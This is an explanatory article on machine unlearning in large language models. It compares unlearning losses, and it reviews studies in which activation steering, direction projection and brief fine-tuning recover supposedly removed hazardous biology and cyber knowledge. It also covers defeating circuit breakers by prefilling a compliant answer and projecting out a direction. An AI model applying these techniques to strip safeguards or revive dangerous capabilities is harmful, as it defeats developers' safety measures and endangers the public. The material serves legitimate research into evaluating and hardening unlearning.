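Unlearning starts from a forget set F, the data whose effect the developer wants to remove, and a retain set R, the data on which performance must hold up. According to Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, most methods minimise a weighted sum of two losses, sometimes with a penalty for moving far from the original model:

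L = a · L_forget + b · L_retain

The retain loss is often just the ordinary training loss on R. The methods differ mainly in the forget loss.

Gradient ascent is the simplest. Ordinary training makes the correct continuation y of a text x more likely by minimising −log p(y | x). Gradient ascent flips the sign:

L_GA = mean over F of log p(y | x)

The loss here is the logarithm of the answer's probability, which has no lower limit. Cutting that probability from 10% to 1% reduces the loss by 2.3, and so does cutting it from 1% to 0.1%. Training therefore keeps changing the weights long after the model has stopped giving the answer. In *Negative Preference Optimization*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) found that general performance soon dropped to nothing and the model wrote gibberish, which they call catastrophic collapse.

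Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) conclude from their survey, *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, that gradient ascent sends the weights along a new path and leaves the underlying representations largely intact. It does not reverse training by returning the model to an earlier state.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a standard way to train chat models on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. For unlearning, the preferred answer w can be "I don't know" and the rejected answer y is the true one. Write p₀ for the probabilities of the model before unlearning, and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ) for a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Then

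L_DPO = −(1/β) · mean of log σ( β log (p(w | x) / p₀(w | x)) − β log (p(y | x) / p₀(y | x)) )

The loss falls as "I don't know" becomes more likely than it used to be and the true answer becomes less likely. The constant β sets how sharply the loss responds to these changes. Zhang and colleagues found that models trained this way tend to claim ignorance too often, including on common-sense questions.

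Zhang and colleagues' own method, negative preference optimization (NPO), drops the preferred answer and keeps only the rejected one:

L_NPO = (2/β) · mean over F of log( 1 + (p(y | x) / p₀(y | x))^β )

Because of the added 1, this loss can't go below zero. Each example pushes on the weights as it would under gradient ascent, multiplied by

W = 2p^β / (p^β + p₀^β)

At the start, p equals p₀, so W is 1 and NPO matches gradient ascent. With β set to 1, W falls to about 0.02 once the answer is a hundred times less likely, so NPO then does little to lower its probability further. As β approaches zero, NPO reduces to gradient ascent.

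Zhang and colleagues tested these losses on TOFU, a set of questions and answers about 200 invented authors. They trained Llama-2 7B on all the authors and then tried to make it forget some. Since the authors don't exist, a copy trained without the chosen ones has no information about them and can serve as a standard of comparison. When the task was to forget 10% of the authors, only NPO with a retain loss brought the model's answer probabilities statistically close to that copy's while largely preserving the model's other abilities. When asked about a forgotten author, the model gave a fluent answer with the wrong facts.

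### Why the knowledge can survive

Gradient ascent, DPO and NPO all measure only the probabilities of certain words, and training can change those without removing the model's knowledge. Before choosing a token, a model scores every candidate, and each candidate's probability is proportional to e raised to its score. Suppose the only two candidates that matter are the correct answer, with a score of 8, and the first word of a refusal, with a score of 5. The answer then has a probability of about 95%.

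If training raises the refusal's score to 15, the answer's probability falls to about 0.1%. The gradient-ascent loss on this example drops from −0.05 to −7, which by that measure is excellent forgetting. But the answer's score is still 8, and every computation that produced it is still in the weights. Anything that later lowers the refusal's score will make the answer more likely again.

Training is more likely to suppress knowledge than to erase it, although either would lower the loss. Fine-tuning starts with weights that already compute the answer and changes them in small steps. The knowledge shares those weights with other knowledge, so erasing it tends to raise the retain loss, while a switch from answering to refusing late in the computation hardly affects performance on the retain set. NPO also provides no further training signal once the output has changed.

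This argument is about what is likely, and the evidence mostly supports it. Arditi and colleagues cite an experiment in which Lee and colleagues fine-tuned a model to be less toxic, then undid the effect by rescaling a small number of weights. None of the unlearning methods in Shankar and colleagues' survey produced a model equivalent to one trained without the data it was meant to forget.

### WMDP and losses on internal activations

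Researchers usually measure a model's dangerous knowledge with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), which Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark*. The published version has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security. Each has four options, so guessing scores 25%. The questions avoid the most dangerous information and ask about closely related knowledge, such as earlier steps in the same line of research or single components of a cyberweapon.

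To check whether this proxy works, Li and colleagues used 122 biosecurity questions that they had judged too sensitive to publish. Two models scored about the same on these as on the public biosecurity questions, both before and after unlearning. Researchers still regularly use WMDP, usually alongside MMLU to detect damage to general knowledge. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (November 2026) reports a new unlearning method's results on both benchmarks and compares the method with NPO and with Li and colleagues' own.

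Li and colleagues say that a model with a low WMDP score probably lacks the knowledge needed to help an attacker, whereas a model with a high score may still be unable to put the facts together. Inferring missing knowledge from a low score is reasonable if nobody has trained the model to score low. The inference is much less reliable after unlearning, because training may have changed only how the model answers, without removing the knowledge.

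Their method, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), tries to get round this by measuring activations partway through the model instead of its output. It picks a random direction u of length one, keeps it fixed, and multiplies it by a constant c. Write h(t) for the activations at a chosen layer on token t, and h₀(t) for those of the original model. Then

L_forget = mean over tokens in F of ‖h(t) − c·u‖²

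L_retain = mean over tokens in R of ‖h(t) − h₀(t)‖²

and the total is L_forget + α · L_retain, where α sets the balance. On hazardous text, the activations move towards a vector that has nothing to do with the subject. On other text, they stay where they were. For F, the team used biology papers and passages from the code-sharing site GitHub, and for R they used Wikipedia articles.

In *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024) show mathematically that RMU's random target makes the model less confident about the next token, so it gives wrong or nonsensical answers. They also found that RMU works less well when applied to middle and later layers.

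Li and colleagues' results, as percentages of correct answers, were as follows. LLMU is an older method that combines gradient ascent with other losses.

| Model | WMDP biosecurity | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | 63.7 | 44.0 | 58.1 |
| Zephyr 7B with LLMU | 59.5 | 39.5 | 44.7 |
| Zephyr 7B with RMU | 31.2 | 28.2 | 57.1 |
| Yi 34B | 75.3 | 49.7 | 72.6 |
| Yi 34B with RMU | 30.7 | 29.0 | 70.6 |
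| Mixtral 8x7B | 74.8 | 52.0 | 68.2 |
| Mixtral 8x7B with RMU | 34.0 | 30.8 | 67.1 |

RMU brought the hazardous scores close to guessing while lowering MMLU by one or two points. LLMU did far more damage and removed much less hazardous knowledge. But RMU's damage was uneven across MMLU subjects. Zephyr also lost knowledge of introductory virology and computer security, which medical students and network defenders need. Li and colleagues admit that the method removes too much, and a retain set of general Wikipedia articles does little to separate hazardous knowledge from harmless knowledge in the same fields.

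RMU's loss is computed on activations at an earlier stage, so a late switch from answering to refusing would not satisfy it. The model can still satisfy it without losing anything, as long as the activations are useless on text resembling the forget set. RMU also changes only three neighbouring layers. The others keep their original weights, so whatever they stored about virology is probably still there but no longer gets usable input. Li and colleagues found that a simple classifier reading the activations did little better than guessing. This shows that the scrambling worked on the questions tested, but it doesn't show what the weights still store.

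Circuit breakers use a similar idea against harmful output in general. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou and colleagues, 2024) describes training that turns the model's activations on harmful content away from those of the original model, ideally to a right angle, while a retain loss protects its other behaviour. Refusal training mostly teaches the model how to begin its reply, but a circuit breaker is supposed to act even after a jailbreak has got the model to start writing a harmful answer. When Llama-3 8B with circuit breakers was given the opening of such an answer, its activations turned away from the original model's as intended, and they often grew much larger too.

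Zou and colleagues compared circuit breakers with monitoring the activations and halting the model when harmful content appears. Unlike a monitor, a circuit breaker changes the model's weights, but the ability to produce harmful content can remain. Schwinn (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, recovered harmful output in every case by altering the vectors that represent the input tokens.

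### The dispute over the word "unlearning"

Researchers use "unlearning" for all of these methods except plain refusal training, and sometimes for that as well. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, want to restrict the word to its original meaning, which came from privacy law. When someone asks a company to delete their data, the company has to produce a model as close as possible to one retrained on the rest of the training set. Exact unlearning produces the same distribution of models as retraining, and approximate unlearning keeps the distance between the two distributions below a stated limit.

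A model's failure to answer a question is weak evidence that it has lost what it learned in training. Yoon and colleagues imagine a model trained on mathematical reasoning examples that the developer had no right to use. The model can't reproduce the examples but still solves the kinds of problems they taught it to solve. It would pass a test that only checks whether it outputs the examples, but the data still influences it unless a model retrained without them could solve those problems too.

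Some researchers would classify gradient ascent and NPO as output suppression, RMU and circuit breakers as obfuscation, and training a model to say "I don't know" as a form of refusal. In their view, the WMDP benchmark measures whether a capability has been suppressed and can't show that the influence of any training data is gone.

Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, agree that the field has mixed up two problems but want to name them the opposite way. They call removing particular examples "untraining" and reserve "unlearning" for removing a whole concept or behaviour, of which the forget set gives only samples. In their example, a model recognises shapes and the forget set contains two circles and a star. After untraining, the model no longer recognises that star but still recognises circles, because many others remain in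 the data. After unlearning, it recognises neither circles nor stars. The standard of comparison for unlearning is therefore a model trained without any example of the behaviour.

Triantafillou and colleagues treat removing knowledge of bioweapons as a central case of unlearning, while Yoon and colleagues don't count it as unlearning. The target set by Triantafillou and colleagues is more useful for security, because deleting the influence of a thousand virology papers achieves little if the model has learned the same things from textbooks. But their standard is hard to apply, since they concede that nobody may be able to list every example of a behaviour in a large training set. Yoon and colleagues are right about the evidence, because a fall in WMDP scores doesn't establish unlearning in either sense.

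Shankar and colleagues distinguish three grades of unlearning. Behavioural suppression changes what the model says, representation-level attenuation weakens the internal trace of the knowledge, and true forgetting makes the model equivalent to one retrained without the data. They judge that hazardous knowledge requires true forgetting, which none of the methods they reviewed achieves. Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind had reached a similar view a year earlier in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025). They wrote that complete removal of a dangerous capability would be ideal but "has so far remained elusive technically", and that it might damage too many beneficial uses.

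### Disabled menu items and deleted code

Of these methods, refusal training is most like disabling a menu item. The capability remains intact, but a fairly simple mechanism keeps ordinary users from reaching it. Likewise, after a site's owner disabled the WordPress plugin Total Donations, its code remained installed and attackers called it.

DPO with "I don't know" as the preferred answer also suppresses a capability without deleting it. NPO does the same in many cases, although the model then gives a plausible wrong answer instead of saying it doesn't know. Gradient ascent can destroy the capability itself, but when training collapses, it destroys the model's general abilities as well.

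RMU and circuit breakers act like a fault that scrambles data on its way to a function, so that calling the function produces rubbish even though its code is intact. This probably makes the capability harder to restore than if it took flipping one setting. In *The Geometry of Ignorance*, Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026) could distinguish RMU from gradient ascent and DPO by the geometry of a model's activations, even when the models' answers scored alike.

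None of these methods removes a capability the way deleting code removes a function. The nearest equivalent is to filter the relevant material out of the data before training begins. Even then, a model may be able to work out some of the missing knowledge from what it learned elsewhere, which a program can't do with a deleted function.

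## How changes to activations revive suppressed capabilities

If fine-tuning stops a model from expressing some knowledge but leaves that knowledge in the weights, anyone who can edit the model's activations should be able to recover it without further training. Several research teams have tried this on models that had supposedly forgotten something. It often works, but not on every model, and showing that a recovered answer came from the model takes some care.

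### Adding a direction and projecting one out

The attacks rely on two operations, which Arditi and colleagues had already used to switch refusal on and off. One adds a steering vector to the residual stream. In the notation of Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, apart from the letter for the state, this is

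h′ = h + m · d

where d is a direction and m sets how far to move along it. Researchers usually find d with the same difference of means that gave the refusal direction.

The other operation is projection, which removed the refusal direction. With r already scaled to length one, it is

h′ = h − (r · h) r

Suppose the residual stream holds only two numbers, its state is h = (5, 0), and the direction to remove is r = (0.6, 0.8). The component of h along r is 5 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 3. Projection subtracts 3r = (1.8, 2.4) from h and leaves (3.2, −2.4), which has no component along r because 3.2 × 0.6 − 2.4 × 0.8 = 0.

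Adding −3r would have given the same result for this state, but not for others. The state (4, −3) has no component along r, so projection does not change it. Adding −3r moves it to (2.2, −5.4), whose component along r is −3. Projection therefore changes only states with a component along r, whereas a steering vector shifts every state by the same amount.

The same example shows how a blocked answer can return. The direction s = (0.8, −0.6) is perpendicular to r, and h has a component of 4 along it. Suppose the model's last step gives a refusal a score of three times the component along r, and gives the correct answer a score equal to the component along s. The refusal then scores 9 and the answer 4, so the model refuses with a probability of about 99.3%. The projection lowers the refusal's score to 0 and leaves the answer's score at 4, so the probability of the answer rises to about 98%.

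In a real model, the vector has thousands of components and the later layers process the altered state in complicated ways. Bigelow and colleagues admit that nobody knows precisely why steering works. Their own account treats it as changing how strongly the model leans towards a behaviour before it has seen any evidence in the prompt. The log-odds of the behaviour are then a sum:

log-odds = prior leaning + evidence from the prompt

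Steering adds to the first term, and examples in the prompt add to the second. Log-odds of −6 correspond to a probability of about 0.2%, −2 to 12%, and +2 to 88%. Steadily strengthening the steering vector can therefore have almost no effect at first and then change the model's behaviour abruptly.

Bigelow and colleagues tested this by asking Llama-3.1 8B whether it would say various statements, using five sets of questions about personas such as a psychopath or a moral nihilist. Their formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with the model's answers at steering strengths that weren't used to fit it. They chose behaviours that a model rarely shows but can easily perform, so the result provides little evidence about forgotten facts. However, it suggests that a recovery experiment can fail because the steering vector was slightly too weak.

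### Steering with an anonymised question

The first recovery study, *Extracting Unlearned Information from LLMs with Activation Steering* (Seyitoğlu, Kuvshinov and colleagues, 2024), targeted "Who's Harry Potter", a version of Llama-2 7B. Eldan and Russinovich had made this version in 2023 by fine-tuning the chat model on obfuscated facts about the Harry Potter series. Seyitoğlu and colleagues wanted a vector that would steer the model back towards the series without supplying any answers.

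They took a question about Harry Potter and replaced the telling names with unrelated ones, using GPT-4 for harder cases such as places and institutions. They did this several times for each question and computed

S(Q) = A(Q) − mean of A(Q*)

where A(Q) is the model's activations on the original question and Q* stands for the anonymised versions. Most of the grammar and the form of the question cancel out, leaving roughly what the names mean to the model. The team added this vector back while the model chose the first token of its answer, and left the rest of the answer alone.

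The test used 62 questions that the original Llama-2 answers easily, so that a wrong answer would reflect unlearning and not a question the model could never answer. Seyitoğlu and colleagues sampled 2,000 short answers to each. An unlearned model still gives the right answer occasionally, but an attacker can't tell which one it is. They therefore scored each answer by how often its most common word appeared across the samples. They measured how well this score separated right answers from wrong ones using AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

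The original model had an AUC of 0.98 and the unlearned model 0.75, so the unlearned model was already leaking suppressed information before steering. Steering raised its AUC to 0.92, though this does not mean it answered 92% of the questions correctly. Steering made the right answer less frequent for a few questions, but for many others, an attacker who picked the most frequent answer would have done better than before.

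The method failed on narrower subjects. Seyitoğlu and colleagues tried it on Phi-1.5, a small model, with 40 questions about two of the invented authors in TOFU. For almost all the questions, the right answer became no more frequent. They also tried 20 questions on GPT-2 XL after using ROME, a technique that overwrites one fact with another. Steering weakened the false replacement but did not bring back the original fact.

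One explanation is that a model associates Harry Potter with his best friend in many ways, through the school, the adventures and the dialogue, and steering restores some of these associations. The model may have learned an invented author's birthplace from a single sentence, so steering it towards the author in general doesn't recover the birthplace.

Peleg and colleagues later repeated the attack on three newer or similar models, with Harry Potter, Star Wars and Shakespeare as the subjects to forget. Their AUC is a different measure, which compares how often answer words appear with and without steering, so 0.5 means that steering made no difference. For Llama-3 8B and Harry Potter, the AUC was 0.93 after unlearning with NPO, 0.90 after RMU, 0.72 after DPO and 0.50 after gradient ascent.

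The two highest figures are weaker evidence than they look. Peleg and colleagues also measured how closely each model's output matched the text that unlearning was meant to remove. The original model scored 0.062, the RMU version 0.063 and the NPO version 0.112. By that measure, neither unlearned version had forgotten anything, so steering had nothing to recover.

DPO lowered the score to zero. Steering then brought back some answer words, but their average frequency score was only 0.076, compared with 0.437 for the original model under the same steering. Qwen2.5 7B after DPO on Shakespeare is a better example. Its match with the forgotten text had fallen from 0.080 to 0.020. Steering gave an AUC of 0.91 and a frequency score of 0.238, compared with 0.373 for the original model.

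After gradient ascent, steering recovered no answer words in any of the nine combinations of model and subject. Gradient ascent may have destroyed the knowledge, or the steering vector may have been the wrong one. Peleg and colleagues also found that gradient ascent left the geometry of Llama-3's activations nearly unchanged, which would be odd if the knowledge were gone.

### A vector built from other authors' data

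A different vector did recover facts after gradient ascent, though in another model and with other data. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2026) translated TOFU into Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish and taught the facts to Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. It then trained each model to forget two of TOFU's 200 authors, with 20 questions per author, mainly using DPO with "I don't know" as the preferred answer. When taught and questioned in English, Qwen scored 93% on these two authors before unlearning and about 90 points lower afterwards.

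Their vector describes what unlearning does to a model, whichever author it is forgetting. To find it, they took the model that still knew everybody and made a copy forget some other authors, chosen from the retain set. They ran the model and the copy on the same questions about those other authors and averaged the differences in their activations to get a direction g. Then they went back to the model that had forgotten the original two authors and subtracted this direction from its activations:

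h′ = h − α‖h‖g

Here ‖h‖ is the length of h, so α sets the size of the push relative to the state it is pushing.

Subtracting g recovered more than half of the lost performance in Qwen and about 90% in Gemma. Xiang and colleagues had computed g from English questions only, but subtracting it recovered some performance in all five languages. When they computed g from Chinese questions instead, the best recovery in Qwen ranged from 38% in Russian to 68% in English. In Gemma, it ranged from 42% in German to 81% in Chinese after gradient ascent, and from 51% to 69% after NPO.

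Random vectors of the same size, used in place of g as a control, also raised the scores a little, perhaps because any large disturbance partly masks the signal that blocks the answer. These gains were much smaller and less consistent than those from g.

Other evidence from the same study is consistent with this. The model's activations on the same question before and after unlearning were similar for roughly the first two-thirds of the layers and diverged only towards the end, where the model prepares its output. Unlearning also didn't return the model to its state before it had learned about the authors. Xiang and colleagues caution that similar activations don't prove that the model is still retrieving the facts, which is why the steering result matters.

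In their experiments across languages, a model taught the facts in English answered German questions poorly, but its score rose by 61 points when it was told to answer in English. It had evidently understood the questions and found the facts but could not express them in German. A model can therefore fail to produce a fact it holds even when nobody has tried to make it forget.

Two features of the experiment limit what it shows about real attacks. Xiang and colleagues used the forgotten questions themselves to tune how strongly they pushed the activations, because they wanted an upper bound on leakage. An attacker without the answers could not do that. More importantly, computing g required the model as it was before unlearning, and an attacker who had that model could just ask it about the two authors. The experiment therefore shows that the facts survived unlearning, but it gives less evidence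 about how easily an outsider could extract them.

Seyitoğlu and colleagues' earlier attempt with TOFU, which failed, steered the model towards the author, whereas Xiang and colleagues succeeded by steering it away from the effect of unlearning. The models and training also differed, so the comparison isn't clean, but it suggests that facts learned from a few sentences can survive unlearning even when steering towards their subject does not retrieve them.

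### Projecting out what training added

Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, found their directions without running the model on any text about the forgotten subject. They subtracted the original model's weights from the fine-tuned model's. A standard decomposition of this difference gives the output directions in which fine-tuning changed each layer most. If training added a mechanism that blocks some knowledge, these directions should include it.

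They then ran the fine-tuned model on ordinary conversations and recorded the range of values its activations took along each direction. When a new input produces a value outside that range, their method flags the input and projects the direction out of the activations. Most ordinary inputs therefore pass through unchanged.

The test used Zephyr 7B after RMU, which pushes activations on hazardous text towards a random vector. The scores below are percentages of correct answers. The cautious setting intervened on about 1% of ordinary conversations and the looser one on 8.5%.

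| Zephyr 7B | WMDP biosecurity | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 63.7 | 44.0 | 58.1 |
| After RMU | 31.2 | 28.2 | 57.1 |
| After RMU, cautious projection | 39.7 | 31.4 | 56.5 |
| After RMU, looser projection | 56.2 | 34.3 | 57.0 |

The looser setting recovered 77% of the performance lost to RMU in biosecurity and 39% in cybersecurity. These are shares of the loss, although the paper calls them shares of the model's original performance. In one example, the RMU model answered a biology question with fragments of words, and after the projection it wrote coherent sentences about the subject.

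Removing a component from the activations probably works so well because it nearly reverses what RMU does. RMU's loss function trains the model to add a large component in a fixed direction when it processes hazardous text. Once that component is removed, the later layers, which RMU did not retrain, get usable input again. Arditi and Chughtai had partly reversed RMU by steering in 2024, but Zhong and Raghunathan got similar results without labelled examples.

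Circuit breakers, which also redirect activations, were no more resistant. Supplying the opening words of a compliant answer never succeeded on its own against the protected Llama-3 8B on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. Combined with the projection, it succeeded on 82% of them, as judged by GPT-4o mini. The model's MMLU score fell by only 0.1 points, so the defence had evidently not removed the model's ability to comply.

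Projection did not restore the forgotten facts in the "Who's Harry Potter" model, although the method detected when the model was dealing with the forgotten subject, flagging 91% of the completions. When asked what kind of creature Aragog is, the unlearned model placed it in a story called "Harry Huggins". After projection, the model correctly named the Harry Potter series and described a giant spider-like creature, but it gave the author as R. L. Stine and said the creature came from the planet Hexaria.

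Zhong and Raghunathan think that fine-tuning on false facts changed something closer to the model's beliefs. That is plausible, because removing a blocking signal restores the old answer only if that answer is still strong enough for the model to give it. If training has weakened the old answer and strengthened a false one, removing a few directions may leave the false one stronger.

Yet Seyitoğlu and colleagues had considerable success with the same model. Their vector pushed the activations towards Harry Potter, whereas the projection could only remove things from them. Their test was also more lenient, because they looked for a correct keyword in short answers sampled thousands of times. The word "spider" in the answer about Aragog would probably have counted as a success. Zhong and Raghunathan generated a single answer at a time and read all of it. The model probably retains many associations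 from the books, but they are too weak to produce a reliable account of the plot.

### Whether the vector carries the answer in

These results may not reveal what the models store. A steered model's output depends on the vector as well as the weights and the question, so the vector might have supplied the missing fact.

Changing activations can also make a model give an answer it never learned. In the two-dimensional example, suppose a model that never learned the answer has the state (1.8, 2.4), with a component of 3 along r and none along s. Projecting out r leaves (0, 0), so the answer scores no higher than anything else. But an attacker who knows the direction for the answer, s, can add 10s, which is (8, −6), to the original state. The answer then scores 10 and the refusal still scores 9, so the model gives the answer.

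In a real model, a vector could also supply the answer if it were computed from texts that state the answer, or from the original model's activations on the questions that the unlearned model can't answer. A correct reply might then show only that the model can read out information that the vector has just added.

Vectors built without the target facts are better evidence because they can't supply those facts themselves. Xiang and colleagues computed g from questions about other authors, and used the same set of directions for all 40 questions about the forgotten pair, which have different answers. A shift that doesn't depend on the question can make the model more likely to answer, but the information about which answer goes with which question has to come from the weights or the question.

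A correct answer after steering may come from clues in the question, because a model that stops saying "I don't know" will start guessing, and some guesses will be right. In their ROME experiment, Seyitoğlu and colleagues found the correct answer among the likely completions after steering when they asked for the mother tongue of Go Hyeon-jeong or the citizenship of Tapio Kantanen. They concluded that the model was guessing from the names and had not recovered its earlier knowledge of these people.

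Guessing probably accounts for only a small part of the recovery that Xiang and colleagues report. When Qwen had learned the facts in one language and had to answer in another, it scored between 4% and 16%, even with some real knowledge. Lucky guesses are unlikely to do much better than that, but steering regained about half of a 90-point loss. Applying the same vector to a model trained without the two authors would be a cleaner control, because that model should gain almost nothing beyond guesses.

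Zhong and Raghunathan's result is even harder to explain away. Projection only removes components, and they chose the directions by how much fine-tuning had changed the weights, without regard to any question. It is hard to see how this could give the model the right answers to four-option biosecurity questions. The rise in accuracy from 31% to 56%, where guessing would give 25%, is strong evidence that RMU left much of the knowledge in place.

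An advantage of the anonymised question is that Seyitoğlu and colleagues could compute their vector entirely from the unlearned model's activations, so nothing could leak in from the original model. If the vector for a question about Harry Potter's best friend contained "Ron", that information must have come from the unlearned model. GPT-4 helped choose the replacement names, but the activations for the questions containing those names are subtracted. The main weakness, which the researchers found themselves, is that names in a question can suggest an answer.

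Failed attempts are much harder to interpret. The results with gradient ascent suggest that one vector may recover facts that another does not, so a failure shows only that this particular change was not enough.

### Gadgets and memory writes

A steering attack resembles a gadget chain in return-oriented programming because both make a system do something unwanted using what it already contains. The attacker builds a gadget chain by supplying a list of addresses of instructions already in the program. A steering attack supplies a list of numbers, and the model's own layers do all the computation. An engineer who checks only for foreign code or altered weights would miss both attacks.

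The resemblance is weaker in how the pieces combine. Each gadget does something small and definite, and an attacker has to arrange several in the right order to build a behaviour that no programmer wrote. The recovery studies only shifted or removed a few activation directions, and this brought back behaviour that the model had shown before its last round of training.

Steering vectors also require far less precision than gadgets. A gadget address that is off by one byte usually crashes the program or runs some other instruction, but a steering vector can be somewhat too long or point slightly the wrong way and still have much of its effect. Even the random vectors in Xiang and colleagues' control helped a little. An attacker can therefore search for a good vector by adjusting it gradually.

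The largest difference is the access required. A gadget chain often begins with outside input, such as a malformed file that exploits a memory flaw. Xiang and colleagues describe an attacker who can already change the model's activations while it runs and who knows which subject it has forgotten. This attacker needs white-box access, which subscribers to a hosted service don't have. Whether a prompt alone could put the model into a similar state is a question of reachability.

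Steering is therefore closer to writing into the memory of a running program. Suppose a program has a premium feature and stores in memory whether the user has paid for it. With a debugger, a tool for inspecting and changing programs as they run, the user can overwrite that value and unlock the feature, which was already in the program, without changing the program's files. Projecting out a refusal direction is much like this, except that a model spreads the equivalent of the stored value across thousands of numbers.

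Attackers can call an unused feature as long as some input leads to it, as they did with the extra headers in Symfony. The owner can respond by blocking that input. Blocking inputs doesn't stop someone with a debugger, so the only defense is for the feature to be absent. Developers of open-weight models face the same problem.

Debloating did consistently protect against gadgets in one way, by moving them so that an exploit written for the standard program no longer worked. A similar defense is possible for models. Zhong and Raghunathan acknowledge that their method needs the fine-tuned model's internal dimensions to line up with the original's, and that somebody could defeat it by shuffling those dimensions. A consistent shuffle reorders the numbers in the residual stream without changing what the model does.

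They add that a large difference between the two sets of weights would reveal the shuffle, and an attacker who noticed it could try to match the dimensions up again. Shuffling also does nothing against a vector computed from the released model itself, such as the one from anonymised questions. It could delay an attacker who has a ready-made vector for the original model, but the suppressed knowledge would still be in the weights.

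## Testing whether a capability is gone or only suppressed

An engineer can confirm that a function has been deleted from a program by searching the source code, but a language model has no equivalent line of code to search for. Requesting the missing feature, as DIFFER did with debloated programs, is also less informative for a model. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, note that a latent capability and an absent one can look identical from behaviour alone, so a developer has to attack the model and interpret the results.

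### What a failed attack leaves open

Testing a model on many prompts gives only a lower bound on how badly it can behave, because some untried prompt might produce a worse answer. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, point out that no search can close this gap, since there are far more possible strings of 20 tokens than particles in the known universe. The gap matters in practice because people have drawn latent capabilities out of many models, sometimes long after release, according to Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) in *The Elicitation Game*.

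Che and colleagues propose adding tampering attacks, which change the model's weights or activations. Somebody who can tamper with a model can also choose its prompt, so

best prompt attack found ≤ best prompt attack possible ≤ best tampering attack possible

The tester wants to know the middle quantity for a hosted model and the right-hand quantity for an open-weight model. Any tampering attack the tester finds gives a lower bound on the right-hand quantity. That bound isn't guaranteed to exceed the middle quantity, and whether it usually does is an empirical question.

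To test whether unlearning removes a capability or only suppresses it, Che and colleagues used eight unlearning methods to try to remove Llama-3 8B's knowledge of hazardous biology, and saved eight checkpoints per method. They added one model published by other researchers, for a total of 65. They attacked each model with five prompt attacks, ranging from human-written prompts to program-optimised strings, and six tampering attacks, which disturbed the activations, pruned weights or briefly fine-tuned the model. Each attack had to work for every question at once, so it couldn't supply the answers one by one.

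The table gives the percentage of WMDP biosecurity questions that the best checkpoint answered correctly for some of the methods. Gradient difference is gradient ascent with a retain loss, ELM is a method for erasing a concept, and TAR is a method designed to resist tampering. The last column gives the score out of 100 on MT-Bench, which grades written answers.

| Model | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack | MT-Bench |
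|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama-3 8B | 70 | 75 | 71 | 78 |
| Gradient difference | 25 | 27 | 67 | 13 |
| RMU | 26 | 34 | 57 | 68 |
| Circuit breakers | 26 | 28 | 66 | 76 |
| ELM | 24 | 38 | 71 | 76 |
| TAR | 28 | 29 | 36 | 12 |

The best tampering attack against circuit breakers raised the score by 40 points. The best prompt attack raised it by only two, so testing with prompts alone would make the method look almost perfect. TAR resisted tampering, but it had badly damaged the model's ability to write, so its resistance is not very impressive. The fine-tuning attacks needed at most 16 training steps and 128 examples, and for six of the eight methods, a single step on 64 examples raised the score by more than 25 points.

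The better of two kinds of fine-tuning did at least as well as the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models. AISI then contributed a prompt attack that the colleagues who built the unlearned models had not seen, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60. Fine-tuning therefore gives a cautious estimate of what prompts can do, but not an upper bound, since the new attack did better on five models. This holds at least for models derived from Llama-3 8B, the only starting model in the unlearning experiments.

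The recovered scores may partly reflect new learning, because these fine-tuning attacks used biology papers. One training step probably doesn't teach much virology, but the experiment had no comparison with a Llama model that lacked the biology knowledge.

### Retraining on some facts and testing others

*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) introduces a test that avoids reteaching the answers it checks. The tester collects facts that nobody could infer from one another, applies unlearning to all of them, and divides them at random into two groups, T and V. An attacker then fine-tunes the model on T and tests it on V. The training text omits every answer in V, so it can't teach them. If unlearning only hid the facts, and training on T undoes the hiding, the answers in V should come back too.

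Their definition of removal is strict. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. If unlearning has removed that fact, the weights should be no different from what they would have been had the true date been 1949. In symbols,

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where Y is the correct answer, U(θ) is the model's weights after unlearning, and I is mutual information, which measures how much someone could infer about one from seeing the other. Accuracy on V gives a rough estimate. High accuracy means that the weights still contain the answers.

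Deeb and Roger mainly tested Llama-3 8B on the dates of twentieth-century events, on MMLU questions, and on a version of WMDP without overlapping questions. They trained on 628 facts and tested on 157 others. The unlearning methods were RMU, gradient difference and training on wrong answers, at strengths that cost the model at most 5% of its accuracy on material it was supposed to keep. They measured success by

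recovery rate = accuracy on V of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy on V of the original model after retraining

The recovery rate was at least 88% for every method on everything the model had learned in its original training. This somewhat overstates the attack's success, because a model that knew nothing would still get about a quarter of four-option questions right. If the original model scores 80%, a recovery rate of 88% means a score of about 70%. That is still most of the knowledge, a little over four-fifths of the original's margin over guessing. Stronger unlearning didn't help much. When the team applied RMU so hard that accuracy on the retain set dropped to 25%, retraining still brought back most of the forgotten dates.

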